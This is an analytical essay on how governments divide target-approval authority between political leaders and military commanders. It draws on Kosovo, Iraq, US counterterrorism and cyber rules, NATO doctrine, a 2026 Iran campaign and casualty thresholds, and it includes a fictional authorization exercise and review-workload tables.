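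Cohen would say that Johnson and McNamara looked at the wrong details. That is probably true, but it leaves a great deal depending on who holds office, because per-target approval gives leaders a chance to ask questions without ensuring that they ask good ones. Cohen's own judgement of the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how easily this can go wrong. That year he praised the planning as an example of the unequal dialogue, but two years later he wrote that he had not foreseen how incompetently the United States would handle the occupation. As the Claremont review points out, the occupation was exactly what a questioning president or defense secretary should have asked about.

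### How many targets a review can handle

Leaders also need time to ask good questions about targets. In Kosovo, the 495 referrals over 78 days averaged about 6.3 a day. The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait, so an average wait of 14 days implies about 89 targets waiting. GAO counted more than 150 waiting at the end of the war, which suggests that referrals were by then arriving faster or waiting longer.

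But reviewing 6.3 targets a day at ten minutes each takes only about an hour. A government that wanted to keep the Kosovo review could therefore have made it much faster by removing layers, without taking any decision away from politicians.

At the pace of the Iran campaign, the minutes themselves become the problem.

| Targets struck per day | Share that a panel reviews | Targets to review per day | Time needed at ten minutes each |
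|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as on the first day against Iran | All | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 1,000 | 64 percent, the Kosovo share for fixed targets | 640 | 107 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 percent | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 340, the average against Iran | All | 340 | 57 hours |
| 340 | 2 percent | About 7 | About 1 hour 10 minutes |

Reviewing all 1,000 targets within a day would take seven panels working around the clock. A government could staff them, but the panels would need to apply the same standard, and no president or minister could follow all their work. If staffs refer only 2 percent of the targets, one panel can review them in an afternoon. At the average pace against Iran, 2 percent is about seven targets a day, nearly the same load as in Kosovo.

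The 2 percent figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In 1999 the higher authorities reserved a far larger share of targets for their own approval. To keep approving individual targets at the pace of 2026, politicians would have to stop reviewing most of the kinds of targets they insisted on seeing in Kosovo, including many that made them nervous.

Even 20 targets a day is too many for a head of government. Bill Clinton saw about ten every four or five days. The panel would therefore have to consist of officials who know how the leader thinks and can refer the two or three worst cases to the leader. It would also have to be on call, because targets would have to wait for a panel that met only once a day. If 20 targets arrived at random times over 24 hours, each would wait about a minute on average before an always-available panel started on it. Real targets tend to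 come in bunches, so some would wait longer.

### Lists drawn up before a war

These daily figures matter much less for targets that staffs prepare in peacetime. Two days before the bombing of Iraq began in 1991, Secretary of State James Baker and his under secretary, Robert Kimmitt, went over the target list with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and Powell. Because this review took place before the bombing, it delayed no aircraft. According to the Hoover essay, Kimmitt later said that they had left the meeting "very comfortable from a political perspective".

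Four panels working at ten minutes a target could have reviewed all of the roughly 9,000 planned targets in the Iran campaign in under ten weeks, if the target files had existed beforehand. NATO lets its staffs build target files in peacetime and warns in its doctrine that targeting needs long lead times. So when a government says it had no time to review its opening strikes, it usually could have reviewed them earlier and chose not to. Secrecy is a better excuse, since every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak.

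Targets that staffs find or develop after the fighting has begun are harder to review. The 4,000 dynamic targets against Iran averaged about 105 a day, which would take 17.5 hours to review at ten minutes each. In theory, one panel on call day and night could just manage to review them all, but it would fall behind whenever several arrived together, and a mobile launcher may move before a ten-minute review ends. If only 2 percent of these targets needed a political decision, the panel would review about two a day.

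A long war also uses up the targets that leaders had time to review before it began. In Kosovo, the 50 or so targets cleared in advance lasted three nights. O'Connor cites Axios's sources as saying that by July 2026 Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Further strikes would depend increasingly on files created after the war began.

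### NATO's review of sensitive targets

NATO already has a procedure, called sensitive target approval and review, for referring a small share of targets. The North Atlantic Council can direct the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to identify such targets, and the criteria go into the targeting annex of the operation plan. If a target meets the criteria and is otherwise valid, the staff put it on the restricted list with a note that must state exactly what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

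Only the authority that imposed a restriction can remove it, so a commander who is short of time can't approve a target that the Council has reserved. A board at NATO's military headquarters can also return the file to the unit that proposed the target for more work before the Supreme Commander sees it.

Each government can review any target it considers sensitive, even if nobody at NATO has flagged it. A national representative at the headquarters, with legal and policy advisers, decides cases that fall within limits set by the government and refers the rest to the capital. Under the doctrine, governments should say early which targets they will want to review, so that planners can allow for the delay. If they did, fewer refusals would arrive when aircraft were already in the air, as some did in Kosovo, though planners would still have to set aside time for the reviews.

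An advocate of much faster targeting gives some support for keeping this kind of review. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) says that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011 and would need to handle hundreds in a war against an equal opponent. Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, recommends cloud computing and advises Oracle, which sells it. He wants commanders to have most authority in advance and machines to direct some strikes with no human decision. But he also says that some strategic targets will need tight control, because a strike on them could bring a nuclear response.

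Even a small review could become a formality. Officials who have approved the last 200 targets may approve the next one without thinking, particularly when a general is waiting. The best reply is that sensitive targets are few and differ from one another, so reviewers have time and reason to read each file. Besides approving or rejecting a target, Clinton could also hold it or ask for more information, and NATO's board can send a file back.

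Having to justify a target may also change what staffs propose, and this could explain part of the fall from 25 targets to five in Baghdad. A low refusal rate could therefore mean either that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals or that staffs have stopped proposing targets they expect to be refused.

### Who flags the target

All of this depends on somebody noticing that a target is sensitive. In NATO's procedure, the Supreme Commander identifies what sensitive targets he can while his staff draft the target sets. Intelligence officers, operations staff and lawyers catch others as they develop and validate the files, and officers may spot more once operations have started. Governments also flag targets for their own reasons. Leaders see only the targets these people send them, so for about 98 targets in every 100, the real political decision is whether to flag them.

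When a staff handles 30 targets a day, experienced people can read every file and sense when something is wrong with one. At 1,000 a day, they will want software to sort the files first. Maven already identifies and prioritises targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), so this would be a small step.

Software should be good at checking every target against the restricted list, the approved categories and the casualty threshold, and it won't skip one because of fatigue. But its checks depend on the accuracy of the estimates and records it uses. If the threshold is 20 civilian casualties, a slightly low population figure can turn an estimate of 21 into 19, and the commander then never refers the target to political leaders. Software also can't flag a target for a reason that isn't in its records, such as a deputy minister's private talks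 with a mediator.

A mistake in the software would also spread further than an officer's, because a badly written rule can pass over every clinic of the same type, whereas a tired officer may overlook just one. Feldstein told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. Media reports have partly blamed outdated intelligence for the strike on the school in Minab, which killed 156 civilians. If a file lists a school as a military building, applying the criteria gives no reason to flag it, whether a person or a program does the check.

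Suppose that 20 of a day's 1,000 targets are sensitive and the software flags 18 of them. The panel could review those 18 carefully and its records would look excellent, but forces would strike the other two without any political decision. Over a campaign of 13,000 targets, the same rates would mean 26 such strikes. Leaders could tell the programmers to make the software flag more targets. But if it flagged 100 a day, the review would take 16 hours 40 minutes. Reviewers would spend most of that time on ordinary targets and learn to approve cases without reading them.

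Officials could also check some of the targets that the software didn't flag, concentrating on places where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the capital or the area near a neutral country's border. A random sample would be less useful, because reading 50 targets a day would take more than eight hours and would turn up one of the two missed targets on only about one day in ten.

Another safeguard is NATO's doctrine that national representatives should have access to the target lists at their level, including proposed ones. An official from a worried government can read the whole list and object to a target that no one else had flagged. This works only if the representatives have time to read the list and their governments don't all rely on the same software to learn what is on it.

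## The case for leaving targets to commanders

Defenders of the "normal theory" that Cohen argued against hold that political leaders should decide what a war is for, what forces must not attack and how much civilian harm to risk, and that officers should choose the targets within those limits. A president who dislikes the results can tighten the limits or dismiss the general.

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, made the classic argument in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He treated officership as a profession like medicine, whose special skill, the management of violence, takes a career to learn. Civilians can control such a profession by drawing officers into politics until they share the government's views, or by leaving them a sphere of their own and demanding in return that they stay out of politics and obey whoever lawfully governs. Huntington preferred the second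 method, which he called objective control, because he thought it kept armies both obedient and competent. His argument extends easily to target lists, though he wasn't writing about them. Whether to spare a country's oil industry is a political question, while which of forty radars to hit first is a professional one. A minister who picks the radar is deciding something he can't judge, and the general can no longer fully answer for the plan.

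The 1991 hunt for Scud launchers is a difficult case for this view, because the commander would have given it fewer aircraft if left alone. But Washington didn't need to pick individual launchers to get what it wanted. It told him that keeping Israel out of the war mattered more than he thought, and his staff planned the hunt.

### What delay and piecemeal refusals cost

Some targets will be lost if commanders have to wait for political approval. In Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*, Bradley Bowman, a former Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that the time between spotting a threat and acting on it can decide whether Americans live or die. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, told Lamothe that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints" on the way up the chain of command. Bryant,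 who was then working at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, thought high-level review made sense for operations with major geopolitical implications, but not for every strike.

Speed also causes mistakes. In August 2021, days after a bombing killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, US forces tracked a man they believed was bringing another bomb and killed him in a drone strike. He was an aid worker. The strike also killed nine other people, many of them relatives who had come out to greet him.

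Targets also depend on one another, as planners in Kosovo found when leaders approved only part of an oil refinery. General Caine described a larger example from Iran at a briefing on 4 March 2026 (transcribed in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Admiral Cooper's planners had worked out what allowed Iran to project power abroad and where strikes would most weaken that ability. In the first days, American forces mostly fired from beyond the reach of Iran's air defences. After wearing down those defences along the southern coast, they began dropping guided bombs from overhead, which they had in far greater numbers than long-range weapons.

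A plan like that also protects aircrews. If even three radars were left off the list to satisfy a minister, crews would have to fly past them. A commander who controls the whole list can change the route, strike another target to the same effect, or wait.

### Approval of counterterrorism strikes since 2013

The United States has moved this authority up and down several times for strikes on suspected terrorists outside what it calls areas of active hostilities, in countries such as Somalia and Yemen. President Barack Obama's administration set out its procedure in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which Donald Trump's first administration replaced with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Joe Biden suspended the 2017 rules when he took office, according to Common Dreams' *'End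 Forever Wars,' Biden Told* (2021), and issued the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in 2022. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's new defense secretary, signed a directive that moved the authority back down.

| Rules | Who approved the overall plan | Who approved a named person | Who approved other targets, such as an explosives store |
|---|---|---|---|
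| 2013 | The president | The head of the agency, if the other top officials all agreed and the president knew; otherwise the president | The agency, by a method written into the president's plan |
| 2017 | The president for any group not already approved, and in some other cases; otherwise senior officials from several departments | Whoever the plan named | Whoever the plan named |
| 2022 | The president | The president, with a review each year | The president, in advance or case by case |
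| 2025 | Not public | Senior commanders, if the target had an official terrorist designation | Senior commanders, on the same condition |

Under the 2013 rules, an agency that wanted to kill a particular person first had its lawyers confirm that he was a lawful target. It then wrote a profile, which had to mention gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. Deputies from eight departments and agencies considered whether capture was possible and how the killing would affect the region, and their chiefs then gave their positions. If the chiefs all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the name, but could not delegate that decision. If they disagreed, or the person was American, the president decided.

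This approval covered a person, and it could come long before any strike. The military or the CIA still commanded the operation, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). The commander needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. If a fleeting chance fell outside the approved plan, the proposal had to go to the president. Officers complained that the cases with the least time therefore needed the highest level of approval.

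The 2017 rules required each proposal to state who would approve strikes and how often the agency expected to carry them out, so senior officials could set the level of approval low or high for each campaign. The rules kept the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Biden's version returned the decision on each named person to the White House. But it exempted self-defence, including the defence of partner forces under attack, so regional commanders could still order some strikes without White House approval.

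Nobody has published the 2025 directive. Hegseth signed it at a meeting with the leaders of US Africa Command, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, and it was unclear whether other commands received the same instructions. A defence official told Riley Ceder of Military Times that the directive was partly a response to White House involvement that officers blamed for slow strikes on time-sensitive targets. Another official conceded to CBS that the shorter process raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

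### What the strike figures can show

The American government counted 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from January 2009 to the end of 2015, or a little over one a week, according to WFSU's *U.S. Releases Procedures For Approving Strikes Against Terror Suspects* (2016). At its average pace, the Iran campaign struck as many targets in about a day and a half, so a review process's ability to handle the earlier workload is little evidence that it could handle Iran's. The official estimate of civilian deaths from the 473 strikes was 64 to 116, though journalists and human rights researchers documented large numbers of bystander casualties. Most of the seven years also came before the 2013 rules, so the count is a poor test of them.

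Somalia is a closer comparison. Conflict monitors recorded 21 American strikes there in 2024, under Biden's rules, and 189 deaths, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In the first year of Trump's second term there were at least 125 strikes and as many as 359 deaths. Deaths per strike fell from nine to about three, but the counts include militants as well as civilians, so they don't show whether strikes became more or less careful. A strike in September 2025 killed a man whom the US military described as an arms dealer for the militant group al-Shabaab. Villagers said he was a respected elder who mediated between clans.

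General Alex Grynkewich, then the Joint Staff's director of operations, partly credited delegation for the faster pace of the 2025 campaign in Yemen against the Houthis, an armed group aligned with Iran. He said authority had passed from the president through Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the operational commander, who could now react to opportunities as they appeared (Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US* (2026) quotes him). He also mentioned "a much broader set of targets". In April 2025, a strike on a migrant detention centre killed at least 61 Africans, according to ProPublica. A more senior reviewer might have asked who was in the building, but might also have approved the strike based on the same file.

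Other things changed along with the approval level. Obama and Biden wanted fewer strikes, mostly on leaders, and Trump wanted more strikes on more kinds of people. A president who wanted 125 strikes in Somalia could have approved a plan for them under any of these rules. On 1 February 2025, weeks before the directive became public, Trump announced that he had personally ordered an attack on the Islamic State there. Former staff told ProPublica that his administration also cut about 90 percent of the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. Those cuts could have made strikes more dangerous whoever approved them.

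The battles in Iraq and Syria were also far heavier than anything in Somalia, and the 2013 rules didn't cover either country. In one week of March 2017, American operations against the Islamic State killed around 50 people at a mosque and 40 in a school in Syria, and more than 100 in a building in the Iraqi city of Mosul.

The swings are fair evidence that commanders with their own authority can strike more often when their leaders want them to, but almost no evidence on whether the average strike then kills more civilians. The 2017 rules show that a government can move approval to a lower level while keeping a strict standard for civilian harm, at least on paper.

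### Cyber operations

American cyber operations went through a similar change, though much of that record is also secret. Under a 2012 directive, PPD-20, departments reviewed operations likely to have significant consequences before they went to the president. Each department could raise objections, such as the diplomatic harm of entering a server in a friendly country. Military officers thought the process was too slow, because an opponent can close off access by updating software.

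In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with another classified document, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, later explained that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. The secretary could then let Cyber Command act without going back to the White House for every operation. That same month, Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which resolved doubt about whether some of them needed the separate presidential approval required for covert action.

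Cyber Command used its new freedom quickly. On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, it cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran propaganda accounts, as the Washington Post later reported. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, told Congress in 2021 that the command had run more than two dozen operations to head off foreign interference in the 2020 election. These examples show that delegation made more operations possible, but not whether the operations worked well or how many mistakes a slower review would have prevented.

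Biden's officials reconsidered the arrangement in 2022. That November, the trade publication CyberScoop reported that Biden was about to leave the Pentagon's broad powers largely in place. If he did, an administration that returned decisions on drone strikes to the president was willing to delegate much of cyber warfare. The government has not published the current rules, so outsiders can't tell exactly who may now approve what.

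### Who approved targets in the Iran campaign

The best-documented decision in the 2026 campaign is also the broadest. Trump sent the order "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck" from Air Force One at 3:38 p.m. on 27 February, according to Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026). Cyber Command and Space Command then disrupted Iran's communications before the aircraft and missiles arrived.

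There is less evidence about how authority was delegated below that order. Hegseth said on 4 March that American forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly". The next day he said that Central Command's authorities were "maxed out" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper*, 2026). This strongly suggests that Cooper could approve most targets himself, much as Grynkewich had described in Yemen a year earlier. But Hegseth was boasting, and he didn't give a casualty threshold, list the targets reserved for higher approval, or say how far down Cooper could delegate his authority.

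Congress had trouble finding out too. In May, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the administration had not shown members the execute orders, which would normally state such limits (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command*, 2026). Even the operation's goals are classified, according to *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026).

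Politicians still chose some targets. Hegseth said on 4 March that he and others had made sure the people behind an Iranian plot to kill Trump were on the target list, and that American forces had killed the leader of the unit responsible. On 13 March Trump announced a raid on Kharg Island, the centre of Iran's oil exports, carried out "at my direction" (The Washington Times, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Trump says US 'obliterated' military targets on Kharg Island* reports that, according to Central Command, the raid destroyed 90 military targets "while preserving the oil infrastructure". Trump said he had spared the oil facilities "for reasons of decency" and would reconsider if Iran interfered with shipping.

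The same division continued after the Pentagon retired the operation's name in May and fighting resumed in July. Trump had said publicly that power plants and bridges would come next when he held a Situation Room meeting on plans to strike strategic targets, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026). In August, planners had a large attack on energy sites ready and were waiting for his final order, according to sources in CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say*. Some of his political aides opposed the attack, and officials worried about its effect on financial markets.

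Trump seems to have reserved decisions about oil and electricity, and perhaps a few individual people, while Cooper's command chose the missile sites, ships and factories. None of this amounts to approving each target. Huntington would probably have recognised much of this division between political and military decisions.

On Iran, military officers urged more restraint than their political leaders did. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" and told the president that forces could lawfully strike roads because Iran might move missiles on them. Current and former officers warned that it was unlawful to bomb infrastructure merely to force an enemy to negotiate, according to The Standard's *Trump aides argue Iranian infrastructure is fair game WSJ reports*. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) credits part of the past two decades'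 progress in limiting civilian deaths to senior officers who came to believe that such deaths hurt their own operations. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan, estimated that every innocent person killed created at least ten new enemies.

A defender of delegation can fairly conclude that asking a politician to approve a target doesn't always make a strike less likely. But the politicians weren't always the more aggressive side, since Trump spared Kharg's oil. Hegseth's idea of freeing commanders also differs somewhat from Huntington's. Huntington wanted governments to leave the military profession's own standards alone, whereas Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025, saying he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

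### When software nominates the targets

Huntington's bargain also depends on officers using the skill that justifies their autonomy. If software finds and ranks the targets and a commander approves nearly all of them, political leaders may have unintentionally delegated the choice to a program. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time for even an experienced general to weigh a building's military value against the danger to its neighbours.

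Burak Oktenli makes a version of this argument in *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. He contrasts Epic Fury with the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had spent years matching 14 very large bombs to two sites and the crews only had to carry out the plan. In Epic Fury, he argues, AI removed the time in which somebody would have checked the data. He cites the school at Minab, which forces struck on the first day using information about nine years old.

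The strike on the school in Minab is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The U.S. Department of War reported that staffs had planned many of the opening strikes long in advance. If the school was one of those targets, the staff had plenty of time to discover that it was a school, which maps had shown since at least 2013. In that case, somebody failed to update an old file, and the speed of the campaign may have had little to do with it. The strike still weakens the case for trusting professionals, because checking the age of a file is part of their ordinary work.

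Commanders can partly solve the shortage of review time by dividing the work, as a government could with several review panels. Twenty approval desks staffed around the clock would allow nearly half an hour for each target, and armies already train junior officers to apply the same limits.

Generals relied on other people's target nominations long before Maven. They used their judgement by asking where a report came from, noticing when a list no longer served the plan, and sending files back. An officer who knows how a sensor fails can question a machine's suggestion better than a minister can. If Cooper couldn't tell whether a nomination was sound, passing it to the White House would not have helped.

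In a memo of 26 May, Cooper at least told his forces that the duty to protect civilians applied to "every target nomination" and every strike, and that at every level they must "exercise judgment" before using their weapons (Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026)). His spokesman called it a general reminder. The memo sets a standard, but it came seven weeks after the 38-day campaign and doesn't show how officers had handled target nominations.

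Commanders were also under pressure to hurry. After visiting the troops in March, Hegseth praised an intelligence analyst who refined target files "faster than the enemy can adapt" (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*). An officer who wants to send a file back needs time to read it and specialists who can say what is wrong with it. ProPublica reported that Central Command had cut its ten-person civilian-harm team to one before the war, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the campaign.

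## The case for approving classes of target in advance

General Short wanted leaders in the Kosovo war to approve whole sets of targets. He later described how he would have liked to discuss this with Clinton, Blair and the other leaders. He would have named six sets: military production, command posts, power grids, the roads and bridges that carry troops and supplies, forces in the field, and air defences. He would then have asked which targets within those sets they did not want him to strike, and put each one on a no-strike list. After that, he wanted "that totality of target set" and no further interference.

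Approving classes of target in advance would spare leaders most of the work. Six decisions can cover 26 targets a day or 1,000, and leaders can make them before the war starts. The commander also knows about the exceptions from the beginning, instead of learning of them one by one when aircraft are already in the air.

Approving classes of target in advance would have been hard in 1999, though. Leaders can only exclude targets they can think of, and NATO had just 50 or so ready when the war began, so the sets they approved would have been mostly empty. Three of the six sets also contained the factories, power stations and bridges that worried governments most. A government that would have refused to approve a strike on one power station was unlikely to approve strikes on the whole grid. In the last ten days of the war, leaders defined a class by the harm that strikes might cause, telling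 Short to attack only targets with a potential for low collateral damage. He complained that they did not consider whether such strikes would influence Milosevic.

### How much of this NATO has adopted

NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine contains most of Short's plan. The North Atlantic Council approves the target sets, and an annex gives 24 examples for a war against a state. Some are fairly narrow, such as air defence forces and missiles. Others are broad, such as "industry", "electric power", "economic leadership" and even "general public". Listing the general public doesn't necessarily mean attacking civilians, because NATO also counts broadcasts and other attempts to influence people as actions against a target. But the sets don't distinguish between military and civilian facilities, so when the Council approves "industry", the staff must still determine whether a particular factory is a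 lawful target.

The Council decides much more in advance when a target might disappear before anyone could get permission to strike it. It approves a table of these time-sensitive targets, which sets out for each type who may order a strike, how much collateral damage is permitted, how certain the identification must be, and what the strike should achieve. In the doctrine's sample table, the head of the air, land or naval forces can approve a strike on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile system. A strike on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs approval from the joint commander above them, and a strike on a political leader needs approval from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. One entry for enemy military leaders permits killing them only if NATO forces can't detain them. The Council can make these political choices calmly, months before anyone spots a launcher. Under the doctrine,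 commanders should keep the number of categories small, because a long list of priorities soon becomes meaningless.

The Council also sets the permitted level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Commander passes this authority down but may keep some of it, and the joint commander can delegate smaller amounts to subordinates. Any target over the limit or outside the approved sets goes back up the chain of command.

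NATO doctrine does not give the commander the independence Short wanted, because it keeps the review of sensitive targets and each country's right to refuse. Staff must record how long a restriction on a target lasts, but the doctrine's list of what a targeting annex must contain includes no end date for an approved target set and no maximum age for the intelligence behind a strike.

### A fictional authorization

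Suppose an alliance is at war with an invented country called Marland, and its political leaders want to let the air commander attack Marland's air defences without asking about each one. They could sign something like this:

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Class | Radars and anti-aircraft missile launchers that Marland's armed forces operate |
| Exclusions | Radars that guide civilian flights; anything within 500 metres of a working hospital, a school or an embassy; anything within 20 kilometres of a neutral country's border |
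| Casualty threshold | The air commander may approve strikes with up to 5 expected civilian deaths or injuries |
| Age of intelligence | Mobile launchers: a sighting in the past 30 minutes. Fixed sites: a picture of the site and its surroundings from the past 72 hours |
| Expiry | Noon on the fourteenth day, or the start of any ceasefire, whichever comes first |
| Refer to the duty minister if | The estimate is above 5, an exclusion applies, foreign personnel may be present, or sources disagree about what the target is |

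On the third day, the staff propose four targets.

Suppose a drone spotted a missile launcher in a disused quarry eight minutes ago, and nobody lives within a kilometre. If this class of target has been approved in advance, the air commander can approve the strike at once, and the minister reads about it the next morning.

The second is a radar on a hilltop, and the latest picture of it is eleven days old. Nothing suggests that anything has changed, but the commander can't strike yet. The commander doesn't need to consult a minister, because a drone can take a new picture. It may show that the hill is still empty apart from the radar, or that refugees have camped along the fence.

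The third is a launcher parked beside a block of flats, with an estimate of 12 civilian casualties. The staff can refer it to the duty minister or look for a less harmful way to attack it, perhaps by using a smaller bomb or waiting for the launcher to drive off. If the new estimate is 4, the commander can approve the strike without the minister. This is a good result if the estimate is accurate, but planners who don't want to call the minister have a reason to underestimate the casualties.

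The fourth target is a military radar at a provincial airfield. The picture is from this morning, the estimate is 1, and none of the exclusions applies. The target meets every condition of the authorization, and the air commander would approve it. But tonight Marland's foreign minister will fly from that airfield to secret ceasefire talks. Only a few people in the allied governments know this, and none of them works on targets.

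A minister who knew about the talks and was approving individual targets would have seen the words "airfield radar" and could have stopped the strike. Under the class approval, someone must foresee the problem and exclude the airfield before anyone proposes the radar. The authorization should therefore let a few named officials add an exclusion within minutes, without giving a reason. However, a sudden exclusion reveals to a roomful of staff officers that something is about to happen at that airfield. The officials might have to exclude three other airfields as well to hide which one matters.

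### What a casualty threshold decides

The threshold of 5 is probably the most political line in the Marland document, though it looks like the most technical. The legal ban on excessive harm gives no number, so whoever picks one is deciding how many civilian deaths to accept for a class of target before someone more senior has to consider the strike.

In Afghanistan in 2007, two forces applied different limits to air strikes. Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) describes a NATO stabilisation force that would not carry out a planned strike if it had reason to think even one civilian was there. American forces on a separate counterterrorism mission had looser rules. Both relied almost entirely on American aircraft controlled from the same operations centre in Qatar. The NATO force depended more on Afghan goodwill, and its member governments were very sensitive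 to civilian deaths.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American threshold was 30 expected civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told Salon that a strike expected to kill that many had to go to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush, but neither needed to know about strikes below the threshold. In January 2003, about 300 targets reached that threshold. The Air Force changed the bombs, fuzes and angles of attack until only about 25 still did. Garlasco said that leaders approved all of these except the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, which held foreign journalists.

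Other accounts give different figures. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that officers had briefed Bush on 24 to 28 such targets and that American forces had struck 20. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air war, said commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold and that all had been approved, according to a New York Times story relayed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He may have included strikes that came up during the war, or counted several strikes on one target. By any of these counts, political leaders reviewed very few of the strikes. Fifty out of the roughly 20,000 strikes in Moseley's figures is one in 400, compared with the 64 percent of fixed targets that went above the commanding general in Kosovo.

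The threshold probably affected what planners proposed more than what politicians refused. By Garlasco's figures, it gave planners a reason to redesign about 275 strikes. If the estimates were right, it saved some lives, but the computer models used outdated population figures, so some of the estimated reduction in deaths may not have been real. The threshold also applied only to individual strikes, not to total expected deaths. Commanders could have ordered ten strikes with 29 expected deaths each, or 290 in all, without asking anyone in Washington.

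According to a 2016 report on i360Gov, commanders in the later air war against the Islamic State could approve some strikes likely to kill or wound 10 civilians in areas of intense fighting if the target was important enough. The riskiest strikes still went to higher headquarters for approval.

Israel raised its own limit within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed up to 1,200 people. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that at one o'clock that afternoon the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The Israeli system had four levels, which permitted zero, five, ten or 20 deaths, and the order made the highest one standard. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians.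 They could sometimes risk five deaths, and rarely ten or more.

The American figure of 30 and the Israeli figure of 20 governed different decisions, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the American rules were looser. In Iraq, 30 was the point at which the defense secretary or president had to decide. In Gaza, a mid-ranking officer could accept 20 without asking a senior commander, unless the target was close to a sensitive site such as a school. The Israeli order also covered the lowest-ranking fighters, whom officers could now attack at home among their families. A limit applied to thousands of junior fighters permits far more harm than the same limit applied to a few headquarters.

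Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. The higher threshold can't explain all of this, because the military also used very large bombs, gave fewer warnings, and often estimated who was in a building from phone use in the surrounding district. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said its methods were lawful and that the scale of the attack, the tunnels and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians made this war hardly comparable to others.

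On 8 October the military also set a daily limit of 500 on the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger, but it removed the limit two days later. This kind of limit could prevent the problem of ten strikes that each endanger 29 civilians, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. In November, the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

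A made-up example shows how much depends on the number. Suppose planners propose 10,000 strikes. They expect 6,000 to harm no civilians, 2,000 to harm one to five, 1,000 to harm six to ten, 700 to harm 11 to 20, 250 to harm 21 to 30, and 50 to harm more than 30.

| Casualty threshold | Strikes that leaders must review | Time needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 667 hours |
| 5 | 2,000 | 333 hours |
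| 10 | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 20 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 30 | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 moves 1,700 decisions from leaders to commanders without any change to the target files. If forces carried out all 1,700 strikes, the expected deaths and injuries would total at least 13,700. Raising the threshold is tempting for a government that is falling behind with its reviews, because this one change can clear most of the queue.

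Leaders can reduce the danger by setting a different threshold for each class, as NATO's table of time-sensitive targets does. For example, they might be willing to risk 20 lives to destroy a loaded missile launcher but none to kill a lookout.

### What the 2025 strikes on Iran show

In a commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli argues more broadly for settling such questions early. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers helped attack Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. The attack took about 25 minutes. Planners had decided long before whether to strike Fordow, which weapon to use and how many to drop, so the lead pilot there made none of those decisions.

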